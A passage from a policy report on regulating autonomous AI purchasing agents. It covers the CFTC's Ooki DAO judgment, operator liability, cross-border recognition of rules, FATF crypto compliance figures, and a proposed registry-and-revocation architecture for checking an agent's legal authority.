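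Enforcing the judgment was harder. Judge Orrick imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned further violations and ordered the website to close. He thought closing it might be "the only way of ensuring the permanent injunction has any effect". The CFTC (2023) said the order also covered companies that provided the site's web hosting or domain name. The order could be enforced through these companies, but they controlled only the website. Ifrah Law's *CFTC wins suit against DAO with potential broad implications for DAO ecosystem* notes that the order did not require anyone to shut down the software on the blockchain.

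The case suggests that people who control an agent together can't avoid the law just by not forming a company. If 200 token holders vote on an agent's purchases and can halt it, a court could treat them as an association. The precedent is fairly weak, because the court accepted the CFTC's factual claims when no defendant contested them. The case also doesn't identify a defendant for an agent that nobody controls any more.

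In that case, it may be best to pursue whoever released the agent. bZeroX's founders had already settled with the CFTC, and Orrick treated the handover to the DAO as a sign that the violations would continue. A law could require anyone who funds and releases an agent to keep a way of stopping it, and hold them responsible if they don't. This duty should not cover everyone who publishes a model or code, since they may not know how others will use it. Allen and colleagues observe that the Tornado Cash prosecutions are similarly based on running a service, not on writing the original code.

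Agents that create other agents would complicate such a law. Fodouop and Ndiaye (2025), in *The AI Agent Revolution in Crypto*, warn that tracing a chain of agents back to the person who started it may become impossible. The person who released the first agent could remain responsible for the others, but a court would need records linking them.

### Customers, intermediaries and shared identification

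Each country's rules could protect customers who live there, wherever the seller is. FATF (2026) found that 39 of the 114 countries with licensing rules for crypto businesses already extend them to some businesses based abroad. For purchases by agents, this approach suits developers better than merchants. A developer can program each country's rules once. A small hotel with guests from 40 countries would have to spend $20,000 if checking each country's rules cost $500, so it might refuse agents from most of those countries.

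Countries can also regulate intermediaries within their borders, such as banks, exchanges and hosting companies, without waiting for an international agreement. Regulators have leverage over these intermediaries because they can threaten licences and assets that are hard to move. But intermediaries that bear the losses from bad payments without sharing the gains from good ones tend to be too strict, and some agent operators would respond by switching to self-custody, where regulators have less control.

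Shared identification would make both approaches work better. Fodouop and Ndiaye want regulators to first develop the ability to identify agents and the people who deploy them, while preserving privacy. In the hotel example, the hotel could use a registration number to find out where to send a complaint without learning the operator's name. A separate body could hold the name and release it under a court order. This protection matters because people can be traced through their online activity. One of the Tornado Cash plaintiffs began using the software after someone linked his crypto activity to his home address.

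Under mutual recognition, countries accept one another's tests and registrations. If testing an agent cost $200,000, a developer selling in ten countries would save $1.8 million by testing it once instead of ten times. Developers might pick the most lenient tester, as they might when private testers compete, so countries would need a common minimum standard and the right to stop accepting a bad tester's results.

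Recognising one another's orders would be more useful for countries, but harder. If Singapore honoured French suspensions, its hosting companies could stop an agent that France could not reach directly. But a government might suspend an agent to hurt a foreign competitor or silence a critic. Countries would probably agree more readily to honour orders about theft than about unfair prices or bad advice.

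### How far anti-money-laundering coordination has gone

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows how much countries can achieve through shared standards that work somewhat like a treaty. It extended its standards to digital assets in 2018, and its July 2026 update reports how many countries have followed them.

| Measure | Countries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully compliant with the standard, according to assessors | 1 of 149 | 1% |
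| Largely compliant | 51 of 149 | 34% |
| Partially compliant | 64 of 149 | 43% |
| Not compliant | 33 of 149 | 22% |
| Report having passed a "Travel Rule" law | 91 of 109 | 83% |
| Report having both passed the law and acted to enforce it | 36 of 109 | 33% |

The Travel Rule requires crypto businesses and financial institutions to pass on information about who is sending and receiving money. Most countries in the survey have put it into law, but only a third have also taken any action to enforce it. Countries reported these figures themselves, and such reports can overstate progress. In the same survey, 124 of 145 countries said they had assessed the risks of digital assets, but FATF's assessors found that only 48 of 149 had met or mostly met the standard for assessing and responding to them.

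The share of assessed countries that were at least largely compliant rose from 30% in 2025 to 35% in 2026. At that pace, it would take another 13 years for all of them to reach that level.

Coordination is weakest for systems that resemble self-custody agents. About 93% of the countries surveyed had not applied the FATF standards to the decentralised financial services that fall under them, according to A&O Shearman's *FATF report on regulatory challenges from decentralised finance* (2026). Only two countries had licensed or registered such a service. The standards don't apply to truly decentralised services, which nobody controls. The Travel Rule also has little effect when one self-custody agent pays another, because there is no business in between to collect the information.

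Counting countries may make the results look worse than they are. Most of the large developers, card networks and stablecoin issuers are based in a handful of countries, so an agreement among ten governments could cover most ordinary agents. It would be less effective against operators who look for a country outside the agreement.

An agreement on agents' purchases would also start from a weaker position. Governments broadly agree that money laundering is harmful, and FATF publishes assessments that can embarrass those that do little about it. They don't agree on whether an agent should ask before buying a nonrefundable room, and nobody assesses their rules for agents. Governments would be more likely to agree on a short list of shared duties, such as identifying operators, reporting serious incidents within days and freezing stolen money. Each country could still decide when an agent needs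 approval.

### Checking the law while an agent acts

Blycha and colleagues think courts and regulators are too slow to govern agents after the fact. In November 2026, they proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which would check an agent's authority at the moment it acts:

1. **Registration.** An independent registry ties the agent to an identified person or company.
2. **Legal instruments.** Contracts and permissions, written so that software can apply them, set out what the agent may do.
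3. **Checking.** When the agent tries to act, software compares the action with these instruments and the law in force at that moment.
4. **Revocation.** Cancelling the agent's authority serves as a "legal kill switch".

For the French parent, an instrument could forbid nonrefundable bookings, and the check would block the booking if the hotel supplied its cancellation policy. A payment mandate with a custom condition could do the same. The architecture mainly adds a record of who is legally responsible for the agent, so the parent would at least know whom to sue. Current protocols for communication and authentication don't establish who that is.

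The legal check is harder to build across borders. Blycha and colleagues want it to take account of the legislation, regulations and court decisions relevant to each action. For the hotel booking, someone would have to decide whether French or Thai law applied, then turn that law into tests that software could run. Lawyers can argue about such questions for years. If the tests were wrong, every agent that used them would repeat the mistake.

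Operators who want to avoid the law have no reason to register. Blycha and colleagues count participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and they discuss making registration a condition of taking part in the economy. If most banks and merchants refused unregistered agents, operators would lose much more by not registering. But those refusals would also exclude a hobbyist whose harmless agent buys $10 of computing a month, unless registration were cheap and easy. And a self-custody agent's key would still work after the registry cancelled the agent's authority, so cancellation would stop only purchases from sellers that checked the registry.

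The registry would itself need limits. If it mistakenly cancelled the registration of a company whose agents place 5,000 orders a day, and took two days to correct the error, the company could lose 10,000 orders. A fast appeal and the power to suspend only large purchases would help. Rival governments are unlikely to trust one registry run by a foreign state, so they would have to recognise one another's national registries.

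Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability without such infrastructure would discourage companies from using agents, because they couldn't manage or insure the risk. Insurers need reliable evidence of what an agent did and who authorised it, but ordinary logs and signed mandates might provide it. There are still no empirical tests that could show whether the architecture works better.

Company procurement would be a good place to run those tests, because buyers and suppliers often agree in advance which country's law governs their contract. A trial could measure how often the check blocks a valid order and how long an agent can keep buying after the registry cancels its authority.
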